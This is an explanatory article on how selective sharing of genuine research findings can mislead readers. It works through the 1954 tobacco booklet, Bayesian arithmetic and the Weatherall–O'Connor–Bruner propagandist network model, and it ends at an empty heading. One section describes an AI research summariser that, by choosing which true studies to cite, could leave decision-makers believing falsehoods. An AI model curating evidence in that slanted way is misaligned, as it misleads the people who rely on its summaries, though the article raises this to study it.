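# Selective sharing of genuine evidence, from models of scientific communities to AI research curators

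## How true findings can mislead when someone chooses which ones to pass on

Selective sharing is the practice of passing on only those of other people's genuine research results that favour one conclusion. A standard example is a booklet called *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which the Tobacco Industry Research Committee released on 14 April 1954. American cigarette makers had set up the committee a few months earlier. It printed 205,000 copies and sent the booklet to 176,800 doctors, according to the proposed findings that the US Department of Justice (2003) filed in its racketeering case against the companies. John Hill, whose public relations firm worked on the booklet, described it as excerpts from important scientific articles, particularly presenting the side opposed to the doctors who held that smoking caused cancer.

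### Selective sharing, fraud and biased production

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the philosophers of science Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) named this practice "selective sharing" and modelled it mathematically. In their definition, the person who shares the evidence takes no part in the research. Scientists choose their own questions, run their studies properly and report whatever they find. Bias enters only afterwards, when that person chooses which results to pass on.

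Fraud involves inventing or altering data, which a thorough enough audit of the laboratory could in principle expose. When someone shares genuine findings selectively, an audit of every study would find nothing wrong.

Making a false statement is different from sharing a selection of true findings. In January 1954 the cigarette companies announced their new committee in a full-page advertisement, which ran in 448 newspapers by the Department of Justice's count. It cited "distinguished authorities" for the claim that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. Critics can check that claim against the evidence as a whole. Someone who only hands over five papers makes no claim about the whole, but can easily make one that may be false by adding that the papers are typical or give a fair picture. Hill made such a claim when he said that his booklet gave "a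 balanced view of the situation".

According to Weatherall and colleagues, the tobacco companies also practised biased production, which means running honest studies of one's own and releasing only those with the wanted result. The unwanted studies stay in the company's files, where outsiders can't find them. With selective sharing, the unwanted studies are public and a reader could look them up, but most readers rely on someone else to choose studies because they don't have the time to do so.

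Real cases rarely involve selection alone. The Department of Justice alleged that many contributors to the 1954 booklet had close ties to the industry, and Weatherall and colleagues note that the booklet also questioned the results on the other side. Selection alone is still worth studying because it shows whether the choice of studies is enough to mislead readers when every study is sound and every sentence is true.

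The person choosing may also know the literature very well. Forster, Bowden and colleagues, in *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, assessed how the tobacco committee reviewed the published epidemiology between 1954 and 1964, and judged the work reasonably comprehensive and unbiased. They treat the committee's use of this material in its publicity as a separate matter. If they are right, any slant would have come from what the committee chose to send out rather than from its reading of the literature.

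In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) use the word "curator" for the individuals, organisations and, increasingly, algorithms that select research for others to see. Their examples include textbook writers, museum curators, policy advisers, industrial propagandists and social media platforms. They do not treat curation as a vice, since nobody can review all the evidence in every field and everyone depends on someone else's selection. A good textbook distorts the body of evidence by leaving out much that is confusing or contrary, but this usually helps students reach a correct belief.

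### Credence, odds and the weight of one study

To measure how far a selection of findings can move someone's belief, we need a way to count evidence. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so a person with a credence of 0.7 in a hypothesis thinks it 70% likely to be true. Odds express the same belief as a ratio. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In general, odds of r to 1 equal a credence of r / (1 + r).

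Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a credence should change when new evidence comes in. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a treatment succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, nobody knows which, and a study of ten patients finds seven successes. The probability of exactly seven successes is 16.6% if the true rate is 55% and 7.5% if it is 45%, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.2. Someone who began at even odds should move to odds of 2.2 to 1, or 69% credence, that the treatment has the higher rate.

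There is a shortcut. Each success is 55/45, or 11/9, times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, and each failure is 9/11 times as probable. One success and one failure therefore cancel, and a study with x successes among ten patients has a likelihood ratio of

(11/9)^(2x − 10)

With five successes, the exponent is zero and the ratio is 1, so the study gives no reason to change one's mind. Weatherall and colleagues give their simulated scientists the same kind of problem, with a success rate slightly above or slightly below one half. In their appendix, they invert the ratio and write it as (1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε), where ε is the distance of the rate from one half. When ε is 0.05, the ratio is 9/11.

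Now suppose that the true success rate is 55%. With only ten patients, a study can easily produce just three or four successes by chance. The binomial probability of fewer than five successes is about 26%, so roughly one honest study in four will favour the wrong hypothesis. A misleading study is one that someone ran honestly and competently, but whose result favours the false hypothesis by chance.

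Larger studies mislead less often. The share of misleading studies falls to about 13% with a hundred patients per study, and to below one in a thousand with a thousand patients. But small studies are cheaper, and a field that runs many of them will keep producing contrary results even if no one does anything wrong. Even for smoking, where the effect is large, dozens of sound studies found no link with cancer while hundreds found one, according to Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*.

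### The twenty-study library

Suppose twenty such studies of the treatment have been published, each with ten patients. A busy official has to decide whether to pay for the treatment and has no time to read them. A curator has read all twenty and will send the official five.

| Successes among ten patients | Number of studies | Likelihood ratio of each (55% against 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.45 |
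| 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.33 |

The library is fictitious but fair. Its studies include 110 successes among 200 patients, which is exactly the true rate of 55%. Five of the studies are misleading, slightly fewer than chance would produce on average.

The first official reads everything, and starts with a credence of 50% that the treatment has the higher rate. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their exponents add. The total exponent is 2 × 110 − 200 = 20, and (11/9)^20 is about 55. The official ends at odds of about 55 to 1, a credence of about 98%.

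Next, the curator sends the five studies with the lowest results, which have 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 successes, for a total of 18 among 50 patients. The exponent is 36 minus 50, or −14, so the combined likelihood ratio is about 0.06 and the official's credence drops from 50% to about 6%. The official is now nearly sure of the false hypothesis, even though all five studies are genuine and the official used the same starting credence and the same rule for weighing evidence as before.

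If the curator sends the five highest results instead (8, 8, 7, 7 and 7), the exponent is 24, the odds are about 123 to 1, and the credence rises to about 99%. The official has the right answer but is a little more confident in it than the whole library warrants. Worse, the five studies show 37 successes among 50 patients, a rate of 74%, and an official who used that figure to decide how much the treatment was worth would overpay. Five studies picked at random would typically contain 27 or 28 successes and leave the official with a credence between 69% and 77%, which is about as much confidence as five small studies justify.

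In all of these cases the official is a naive reader, someone who updates on the studies shown as if nobody had selected them. The official's calculation would be correct if the five studies had reached the desk by chance. Its likelihood ratio compares how probable these results are if the treatment works 55% of the time with how probable they are if it works 45% of the time. A sophisticated reader takes the selection rule into account and compares how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that *this curator* would have presented *these five* studies. A curator who set out to find five discouraging studies among twenty could probably have done so under either hypothesis, so the five studies are much weaker evidence than their results suggest.

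The official could hardly have noticed the selection from the total. If the true rate were 45%, five unselected studies would produce 18 or fewer successes in 50 about one time in eight, which is not unusual. The individual results are a little more suspicious, because none of the five studies had more than four successes, and at a true rate of 45% that would happen only about 3% of the time. But few officials will work this out while reading a briefing note, and a curator worried about being noticed could include a study with five successes and still achieve most of the misleading effect.

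The damage is also reversible. If the misinformed official then sees the other fifteen studies, their combined likelihood ratio of about 900 raises the credence from 6% back to 98%, because Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in whatever order the evidence arrives. The harm came from leaving out those fifteen studies; the five discouraging ones were sound evidence that a person who wanted the truth would have wanted to read along with the rest. The public health bodies that judged the smoking evidence in the 1950s based their conclusion on the wider body of research. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts how a study group with members from the American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute and two heart organisations concluded in 1957 that the "sum total of scientific evidence" established smoking as a cause of lung cancer beyond a reasonable doubt.

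The library is a large simplification. It allows only two possible success rates, and its studies are independent and identical in size and quality. Real literatures contain large and small trials, good and poor designs, and different doses and patients. Some of these differences make slanted selection harder. If researchers had put the same 200 patients into a single trial, it would have produced one result with a likelihood ratio of 55, and a curator could not have shared the discouraging part without splitting up the trial. But variety also helps a slanted curator, who in a real field can nearly always find a respectable reason to leave out a given study. In the library, the only reason to prefer a study with three successes to one with seven is the result.

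### The question for AI systems

An AI system that searches the research literature and writes a summary for a decision-maker is a curator in this sense. Even if every study it cites exists and every figure it reports is correct, it must still choose what to include, because the literature is long and the summary is short. The example of the official with five studies shows that the truth of each item does little to protect the reader. The slant doesn't have to be deliberate. A search that happened to rank the discouraging studies first would leave a naive reader at the same 6% as a curator who hid the others on purpose. The question is when a system that reports only true findings will leave the people who rely on it with false conclusions, and how to prevent this.

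Four kinds of evidence bear on how selective sharing of true findings can mislead people. Mathematical models can show the exact effect of a selection rule, but only for readers who form beliefs the way the modeller assumes. Experiments test real people, who may be more gullible or more suspicious than a Bayesian. Company archives and trial records document what curators with a stake in the answer did, but it is much harder to learn from them how many people changed their minds as a result. Tests of AI systems address the question most directly, but their results go out of date the fastest.

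## The network model of a propagandist who shares only real results

The official in the twenty-study library saw only the five studies the curator sent. Most officials can also talk to some of the scientists. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, policymakers hear from both scientists and a propagandist, and every result they receive is genuine. In many of the simulations, the policymakers still become nearly certain of a falsehood while the scientists become nearly certain of the truth. Whether this happens depends mostly on the share of scientists the policymakers hear from and on how often an honest study gives a misleading result.

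### Learning from neighbours

The basic model comes from economics. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) studied people who must choose repeatedly between actions without knowing how well each one works, such as farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. In its simplest example, people choose between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a new one, without knowing whether the new one succeeds somewhat more or somewhat less often than that. Each person takes whichever action looks better, observes their own outcome and their neighbours' outcomes, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses again.

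These people are only partly rational. They learn from a neighbour's harvest but not from the neighbour's choice of crop, even though someone who plants a new crop has probably seen evidence in its favour. They also take the action that looks best now and never experiment just to learn. Bala and Goyal made both simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable, and both carry over to the propagandist model.

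Anyone who gives up on the new action stops learning about it, so a community can get stuck. Bala and Goyal (1998) prove in *Learning from Neighbours* that everyone in a connected society ends up with the same payoff, but it need not be the best one available. In one example, infinitely many people stand in a line, each watching the person on either side. The new action is better and everyone is inclined to try it, and this society settles on it. But if everybody also watches a small "Royal Family", a run of bad luck in that family can lead everyone to abandon the new action at once, and no further evidence ever arrives to correct the mistake.

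In 2007 the philosopher of science Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, replaced the farmers with scientists. He imagined four medical researchers with credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment beats the old one. Only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but both happen to get a slightly discouraging result, one that is 1.5 times as probable if the treatment is worse. After all four hear both results, their credences are about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so nobody ever tests the treatment again, even though it is better. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard her colleague's result, her credence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another study.

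### How the propagandist model runs

Weatherall and colleagues keep Zollman's scientists and add two new kinds of agent. There are K scientists and two options. Option A succeeds 50% of the time, and everyone in the model knows this. Option B is better, with a success rate of 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each scientist starts with a random credence between 0 and 1 that B is better.

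The scientists share results through one of two networks. In a cycle, they form a ring, and each scientist shares results with the two next to them. In a complete network, every scientist shares results with all the others.

Policymakers start out sceptical, with random credences between 0 and 0.5 and therefore an average of 0.25. They do no research and influence nobody. Each one listens to a fixed set of k scientists. The propagandist sees the results of all K scientists and can reach every policymaker. A round then goes as follows:

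1. Each scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it on n patients. The others use A, which gives them no information about B.
2. Each scientist updates by Bayes' rule on their own result and on the results of their neighbours in the network.
3. The propagandist picks out every study of B with successes in fewer than half of its patients, and sends all of these studies to every policymaker.
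4. Each policymaker updates by Bayes' rule on the results of the k scientists and on whatever the propagandist has sent.

The simulation ends when every scientist has a credence above 0.99 that B is better, or when every scientist has given up on B. Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. They discarded the runs in which the scientists got the wrong answer, which were never more than a tenth of the total, so the results describe what policymakers believe when the scientists get the right answer.

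The twenty-study library could be one round of this model, with K = 20, n = 10 and a success rate of 55%. The propagandist would send the five misleading studies, with 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 successes. Suppose a policymaker with a credence of 25% also hears from ten of the twenty scientists, whose results are a typical mixture, with 55 successes among 100 patients. The scientists' results alone would raise the policymaker's credence to about 71%, but adding the propagandist's five studies would bring it down to about 13%.

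### What the simulations found

When the scientists reach consensus, the average policymaker's belief depends heavily on the share of scientists consulted. With twenty scientists in a cycle, ten patients per study and a success rate of 55%, policymakers who face no propagandist lag a little behind the scientists but get the right answer. With a propagandist, they become convinced that the worse option is better, though the effect is weaker when they consult more scientists. Weatherall and colleagues found the same trend at every setting they tried, with 4 to 50 scientists, 1 to 1,000 patients per study and success rates from 51% to 70%.

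A larger difference between the two options makes policymakers harder to fool. The same twenty scientists produce fewer misleading studies when B succeeds 60% or 70% of the time, so the propagandist has less to send. In simulations where each policymaker heard from half of the scientists, policymakers came to hold the true belief as B's success rate rose, with or without propaganda. Weatherall and colleagues point out that medical research is often at the difficult end of this scale, because human bodies vary so much that the data are often ambiguous.

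Larger studies also help. With ten scientists in a complete network and policymakers who hear from nine of them, the propagandist has almost no effect once the studies are large enough. Weatherall and colleagues also divided a fixed total of 100 patients per round among different numbers of scientists, such as ten scientists with ten patients each or two with fifty each. When a propagandist was present, policymakers did steadily worse as the studies got smaller. The split otherwise made no difference to whether policymakers learned the truth.

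A larger scientific community makes the propagandist's job harder only if policymakers consult more scientists as the community grows. If they have time for only ten, they hear from ten whether the community has twelve scientists or fifty, but the propagandist searches the whole community and finds more misleading studies in a larger one. Policymakers' beliefs often get worse as the community grows, though not always, because its size also affects how quickly the scientists agree.

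### The tug of war formula

In their appendix, Weatherall and colleagues describe the average policymaker's progress as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist:

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

Here B(t) is the policymaker's credence in the truth at round t, Y_S is the average effect of hearing from the scientists, and Y_P is the average effect of hearing from the propagandist. Y_S is always above 1 and Y_P is always below 1. If their product is above 1, the policymaker moves towards the truth.

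For the scientists' side, they assume that each study comes out exactly average:

Y_S = [1 / (B + (1 − B)X)]^(rk), where X = [(1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε)]^(2nε)

X is the likelihood ratio of an average study, inverted so that it measures support for the false hypothesis. The fraction in square brackets is Bayes' rule for one such study. The exponent is the number of informative studies the policymaker hears about, where r is the fraction of scientists testing B.

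The propagandist's side has the same form, but with an average misleading study in place of an average study:

Y_P = [1 / (B + (1 − B)X̃)]^(rz), where X̃ = [(1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε)]^(2Ẽ − n)

Ẽ is the average number of successes in a misleading study, and z is K times the probability that a study misleads. When n is 10 and ε is 0.05, Ẽ is about 3.5, X is 0.82, and X̃ is about 1.84, so an average misleading study has more influence than an average study.

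A larger n usually makes misleading studies rarer, but it also makes each one more convincing. When studies are very small, increasing n can even make misleading ones more common. At a success rate of 55%, and counting only studies with an even number of patients, the share that mislead rises from 20% with two patients to 26% with ten, then falls. It rises at first because very small studies often end in a tie, which supports neither side and gives the propagandist nothing to send.

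The formula is only a rough approximation, though. It uses the policymaker's credence at the start of the round for every study in that round. Weatherall and colleagues say this works best when beliefs change slowly. For a policymaker at 25% who hears from ten scientists with no propagandist, the formula gives a new credence of 108%, which is impossible.

The formula can also get the direction wrong. If a policymaker hears from eighteen of twenty scientists, the formula moves them towards the truth from a credence of 25% but away from it at 90%. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that which side is winning depends on the policymaker's current belief as well as the parameters. But the reversal comes from holding the credence fixed within the round. If the policymaker instead uses Bayes' rule to update on the same average results all at once, the combined likelihood ratio is either above 1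 or below 1 regardless of the starting credence, so the direction is the same at 25% and 90%.

### How many scientists a policymaker needs to hear

A simpler derivation, which is not in the paper, avoids the problem by using the logarithm of the odds. Each study then adds a fixed amount to the log odds, wherever the policymaker started, instead of multiplying the odds. Because one success cancels one failure, as in the twenty-study library, a study's weight is its successes minus its failures. One unit of weight is what a single success adds to the log odds.

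At a success rate of 55%, an average study of ten patients has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it adds 1 unit. A policymaker who hears k scientists gains k units per round on average. About 26% of the studies mislead, and these have on average about three more failures than successes, so the propagandist gets about 0.79 units of discouraging evidence out of each scientist per round. When all the scientists test B, the average change per round is

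k × 1 − K × 0.79

With one propagandist, the policymaker drifts towards the truth only if k/K, the share of all scientists the policymaker listens to, is above about 0.79. In a field of twenty scientists, that means listening to at least sixteen.

The general formula is

average change = k × 2nε − K × D

where D is the sum, over every result x below n/2, of the probability of x times (n − 2x). The threshold is D/(2nε). If only some of the scientists test B, both terms shrink in the same proportion, so the policymaker moves more slowly but the threshold stays where it was, as long as the scientists consulted are typical of the field.

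In the version described so far, a policymaker who hears about a discouraging study from the scientist who ran it, and then hears about it again from the propagandist, updates on it twice. If policymakers count each study only once, the propagandist adds something new only when sending studies by the K − k scientists whom the policymaker does not hear. The average change becomes

k × 2nε − (K − k) × D

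and the threshold becomes D/(2nε + D), which is about 44% for studies of ten patients.

| Patients per study | Studies that mislead | Share of scientists a policymaker must hear, with double counting | The same, with each study counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | more than 100% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 79% | 44% |
| 20 | 25% | 47% | 32% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% | 8% |

All of these figures are for a success rate of 55%. Increasing the size of each study from ten patients to fifty lowers the share of misleading studies only from 26% to 20%, but it lowers the threshold from 79% to 20%. The threshold falls more because the average honest study becomes five times as informative, while the discouraging evidence that the propagandist can get from each scientist hardly changes. So studies can protect policymakers even when a sizable share of them are misleading, as long as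 they are large enough for the honest average to outweigh the unlucky results.

A larger difference between the treatments also lowers the threshold. With ten patients per study and double counting, the threshold is 79% when B succeeds 55% of the time, 41% at 57.5%, 24% at 60% and 3% at 70%. The threshold depends roughly on ε multiplied by the square root of n, so if the difference is half as large, studies need about four times as many patients to keep the same threshold.

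By these thresholds, policymakers who hear from half of the scientists should switch from moving toward the false belief to moving toward the true one at a success rate between 55% and 57.5%. This fits the simulations, in which Weatherall and colleagues found that policymakers come to hold the true belief as the rate rises. The thresholds also show how large a field can be before an official who consults ten scientists starts to drift toward the false belief. The limit is twelve scientists when each study has ten patients, and fifty scientists when each has fifty.

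The thresholds describe average drift, which luck can easily outweigh in any one round. When a policymaker hears ten of twenty scientists and studies have ten patients, the log odds drop by about 1.2 per round on average, but the typical random swing is about 3, so some policymakers will move towards the truth for several rounds. Drift grows in proportion to time and random swings grow only with its square root, so the side with the advantage becomes more likely to win as the process continues. By the twenty-fifth round, the average total drop is about 29 and the typical swing is about 15.

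### Slow agreement helps scientists but can hurt the public

This makes the time scientists take to agree very important and puts the model in conflict with Zollman's best-known result. Zollman compared cycles and complete networks with a wheel, which is a cycle plus one scientist whom everyone hears. He ran each network 10,000 times. At every size he tried, the cycle found the truth most often and the complete network least often. When he tested every possible network of three to six scientists, the networks with fewer links were again more reliable and slower.

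This is the Zollman effect. In a well-connected community, everyone hears about an unlucky run of results at once, and they may all drop the better theory. In a cycle, those results reach only a few people. The rest keep testing the theory, and their results can eventually persuade the others to return to it. Philosophers have taken this to mean that some temporary disagreement is good for science, even if it arises because scientists don't know about one another's work.

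The extra time can harm policymakers who face a propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues compared the two networks on an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy case, with a success rate of 70% and twenty patients per study, policymakers did better when the scientists were in a cycle, because the slower consensus gave the policymakers more time to learn. In the hard case, with a success rate of 55% and five patients per study, they did better with the complete network, because the scientists agreed sooner and the propagandist had fewer rounds in which to find misleading results.

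The log-odds thresholds explain the difference. In the easy case, a policymaker needs to hear from fewer than 1% of the scientists to move toward the truth, so more time helps. In the hard case, the threshold with double counting is above 100%, so the propagandist moves even policymakers who hear from every scientist away from the truth. A quick consensus can only end the simulation before they have moved too far.

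How often the conflict arises depends on how common the Zollman effect is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings and finds the effect in only a small part of that range. Zollman had set the better option's success rate at 50.1%, barely above the other option's 50%. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrank to less than two percentage points at a success rate of 51% and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in large communities, while the extra time the cycle needed grew. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, scientists in the complete network found the truth 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while those in the cycle found it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

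The Zollman effect therefore needs a small difference between the options, little data per round and few scientists. The first two conditions also favour a propagandist. At Zollman's settings of 50.1% and 1,000 trials, a policymaker who counts each study once would need to hear from about 85% of the scientists to avoid being misled, and one who counts some studies twice would be misled even after hearing from them all. Slow agreement is therefore likely to do the most harm to a public that hears from a propagandist under the same conditions in which it most helps the scientists. A larger field, by contrast, weakens the Zollman effect but gives a propagandist more influence over policymakers who keep consulting the same few people.

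It isn't clear that real communities should try to disagree for longer. In the 2016 preprint of *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing contact between scientists "a robustly poor recommendation". They suggested better ways to stop a field from settling too early, such as having stubborn researchers keep testing an unpopular theory, or requiring more data before accepting or rejecting one. Requiring more data would also stop the propagandist from relying on small studies.

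Distrust among scientists also causes delay. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) extends Zollman's simulations to agents who discount evidence from their neighbours, and reports that discounting delays convergence to the truth. These simulations don't include a propagandist, but if the delay carried over to a hard problem, a propagandist who got scientists to doubt one another's results would also gain time, without misleading any of them about the question itself.

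### How much depends on double counting

Weatherall and colleagues defend double counting as realistic, since evidence that people hear repeatedly may influence them more. When they reran the simulations without it, the results were qualitatively similar, but the propagandist was less effective, particularly against policymakers who heard from many scientists.

For studies of ten patients, the share of scientists that a policymaker has to hear to avoid drifting towards the falsehood falls from 79% with double counting to 44% without it. With double counting and a success rate of 55%, a policymaker who hears every scientist in the field can still drift towards the falsehood if studies have seven patients or fewer. This no longer happens without double counting, because someone who hears every scientist has already seen everything the propagandist could send.

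This matters because Weatherall and colleagues claim that selective sharing works even when policymakers "rationally update on all evidence available to them". Someone who recognised a study and updated on it a second time would not be updating rationally, so the claim has to rest on the version in which each study counts once. It holds in that version, since 44% of a scientific field is still far more than most officials could consult, though by a much smaller margin.

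People may still double count evidence. A single trial can reach an official as a journal article, a press release, a line in a review and a remark at a hearing, and it takes some care to notice that these are all the same trial. Experiments are needed to find out how often officials miss the repetition, because the model can only show how much missing it would distort their beliefs.

The thresholds also apply only to naive readers, who keep trusting a source that has never sent them an encouraging result. Weatherall and colleagues mention that policymakers might identify such a source from its statistics, or adjust how they update their beliefs, but leave both possibilities for later work.

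### What an idealised model can show

Even with each study counted once, the model leaves out a great deal. It has only two hypotheses, every study has the same design and size, and nobody changes whom they listen to. Perhaps the most important omission is that scientists send policymakers their results but never their conclusions. At the end of a run, every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better, while the policymakers may be nearly sure of the opposite. A policymaker would learn more from one scientist's conclusion about the evidence as a whole than from hundreds of individual studies.

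*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) suggests that hearing others' overall judgements can help people who have seen an unrepresentative part of the evidence reach the right conclusion. Its simulated agents weigh two eighteenth-century theories of combustion, the phlogiston theory (burning releases a substance) and the oxygen theory (burning takes one up). Half of the sixteen agents see only how much gas a burning material absorbs. The other half see only how its mass changes, which is where the two theories disagree. When the agents shared what each theory led them to expect but not which theory they favoured, those who saw only gas wrongly settled on phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. The model does not test selective sharing, because none of its agents is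 trying to mislead the others and they learn by a different rule.

This would protect policymakers only if they could tell whose judgement to trust. Weatherall and colleagues note that propagandists often pose as credentialed scientists and sometimes are. These propagandists would offer judgements too.

Philosophers of science often say that a model this simple gives a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows that something could happen in principle but not that it does. Weatherall and colleagues claim more for their model, which they call "how-potentially", meaning that it is realistic enough to explore processes that might really occur. They add that it strengthens the historical case about tobacco, which rests on the archival work of Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, by showing what would have happened with and without a propagandist. The historical record always includes other possible causes,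 such as political donations or the fact that many doctors and legislators smoked, whereas in a simulation one can remove the propagandist and change nothing else.

In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja argue that the models of scientific communities in the recent literature do not justify conclusions about how real scientists behave. They do not think that limiting the models to "how-possibly" claims makes them more valuable. They ask for two kinds of robustness analysis, which checks whether a result holds when the modeller changes the assumptions. They think models that passed these checks could provide evidence on philosophical and historical questions. Writing alone, Šešelja takes the milder view that these models are mainly exploratory but can still teach us something about scientific rationality in theory.

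Rosenstock and colleagues, two of whom also built the propagandist model, take a middle position. They think a modelling result deserves more attention if it holds up when the model changes, or if there is good reason to think its conditions exist in the real world. They found that the Zollman effect held up poorly when they changed the model. They also admit that nobody knows which real communities match which settings, because the models leave so much out.

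By this standard, the selective-sharing result does better than the Zollman effect. Weatherall and colleagues found the same trends with both networks, across a wide range of settings and without double counting. The log-odds derivation also shows that the central result depends very little on the network. The direction of drift follows arithmetically from three conditions: studies sometimes mislead, someone collects the misleading ones from the whole field, and readers hear from part of the field and don't correct for selection. But none of the checks changed the way policymakers learn, which is the assumption the result depends on most.

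The tobacco case is harder to settle, and Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone can't establish what happened. Their findings also make smoking a slightly awkward example, because selective sharing works best when the effect is small, and smoking has a large effect on lung cancer. If the studies of the 1950s were like the model's studies at a success rate of 70%, an official who listened to even a few independent scientists should not have been misled. Either the evidence that officials and doctors saw was much less clear than the full literature later became, or they heard from hardly any independent scientists, or the industry's success owed much to factors the model leaves out. Only records of what the companies sent, and to whom, could help decide between these explanations.

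## Models of other ways to select true findings

Selective sharing is only one way to mislead people with true findings. A company can also run its own studies and publish the ones it likes, fund scientists whose methods happen to suit it, or publicise a real cause of harm unrelated to its product. Journalists can mislead unintentionally by giving both sides equal space or reporting only the most striking results. Hearing from more scientists protects policymakers against selective sharing, but protects them much less against some of these other practices.

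### Publishing only the studies that suit

In the second model by Weatherall and colleagues, the propagandist practises biased production instead of selective sharing. Each round, the propagandist runs honest studies of option B on a fixed number of patients and sends policymakers only the studies in which B did badly.

Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist should always divide the patients into the smallest possible studies. If B has a success rate of 55%, a thousand one-patient studies would produce about 450 failures. The propagandist could publish only those, so policymakers would never see B succeed. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B and leave the propagandist with nothing to publish.

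The log-odds method used earlier for selective sharing can also measure this effect. Suppose the propagandist has fifty patients and B succeeds 55% of the time. Each failure without a success to cancel it lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by ln(11/9), or about 0.2. If each patient is a separate study, the propagandist can share only the failures. There are 22.5 of these on average, and together they lower the log odds by about 4.5. In larger studies, successes in the same study cancel most of the failures, so the propagandist can't share those failures separately.

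| How the propagandist divides fifty patients | Average change in log odds | Effect of that change on a credence of 50% | Honestly reported patients needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty studies of one patient | −4.5 | falls to 1% | 225 |
| Five studies of ten | −0.8 | falls to 31% | 40 |
| One study of fifty | −0.2 | falls to 45% | 10 |

If the propagandist reported every result, the same fifty patients would raise the log odds by about 1.0 on average, and a credence of 50% would rise to 73%. The average increase would be the same however the propagandist divided the patients into studies, so the size of the studies matters only because the propagandist can leave some of them out.

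One-patient studies would be hard to pass off as real evidence. Even if B succeeded only 45% of the time, 22 failures in a row would happen about once in 500,000 attempts, so anyone who looked at the pattern would suspect selection. Weatherall and colleagues accept that the propagandist has to use the smallest studies that readers will tolerate.

They also conclude that selective sharing often works better than biased production, especially in a large field with a hard problem. The arithmetic supports this as long as readers don't accept tiny studies. In a field of twenty scientists who each test B on ten patients, the misleading studies from one round contain about 16 more failures than successes. A propagandist would have to run about twenty new ten-patient studies per round to produce that much discouraging evidence, which is as much research as the entire field does. With one-patient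 studies, the propagandist would need only about 35 patients rather than 200.

Research also carries risks that sharing does not. It costs money, it may not produce the wanted result, and readers may dismiss it because of who paid for it.

Field size also affects biased production and selective sharing differently. In the biased production model, extra scientists never help the propagandist, because the propagandist doesn't use their results. A propagandist who runs ten one-patient studies per round produces about 4.5 failures on average. A policymaker can outweigh these by listening to five scientists with ten patients each, whether the field has ten scientists or fifty. Against selective sharing with double counting, the same policymaker would need to hear from eight scientists in the smaller field and forty in the larger one.

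### One study from each side

Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who does not want to mislead anyone. The journalist sees all the scientists' results and is the policymakers' only source of information. Each round, the journalist reports two results chosen at random, one from those that favour B and one from those that favour A. If one side has no new result, the journalist repeats that side's result from the previous round.

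The idea comes from the Fairness Doctrine, a US Federal Communications Commission policy from 1949 to 1987 that required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way. In practice, this often meant giving each side roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues cite Oreskes and Conway's argument that the tobacco industry used the doctrine to insist on coverage of research that favoured the industry.

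They compared this journalist with one who reports two results chosen at random and one who reports everything. Balanced reporting never led to more accurate beliefs than either alternative, and in many settings it led to much less accurate ones. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

Policymakers who receive balanced reports make progress at all because honest results that favour the better option tend to be a little stronger than those that favour the worse one. With ten patients per study and a success rate of 55%, the average encouraging study has about 3.55 more successes than failures, and the average discouraging one has about 3.03 more failures than successes. A balanced pair, with one study of each kind, therefore adds only about 0.53 successes to the policymaker's total. Two studies picked at random add 2, and twenty studies reported in full add 20. At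 these average rates, a policymaker would take about 54 rounds to go from a credence of 25% to 99% with balanced reporting, 14 rounds with random reporting and 2 with complete reporting.

In the twenty-study library, a balanced curator might send the official two encouraging studies, two discouraging ones and one with five successes. On average, this would leave the official with a credence of about 56%, compared with about 98% after reading the whole library. The official would think the question was still open when the evidence had nearly settled it. This may be enough for anyone who profits from delay, even though the official wouldn't confidently believe anything false.

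Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a journalist who reported only surprising results. Policymakers sometimes ended up with the wrong belief, but the outcome depended so much on the size of the studies that the researchers considered the results ambiguous. They also warn that literature reviewers who pick the work that best supports the conclusion they think is right must rely on their own beliefs to choose it, so an honest review can pass the reviewer's mistakes on to readers.

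### Exaggeration, extreme events and balance

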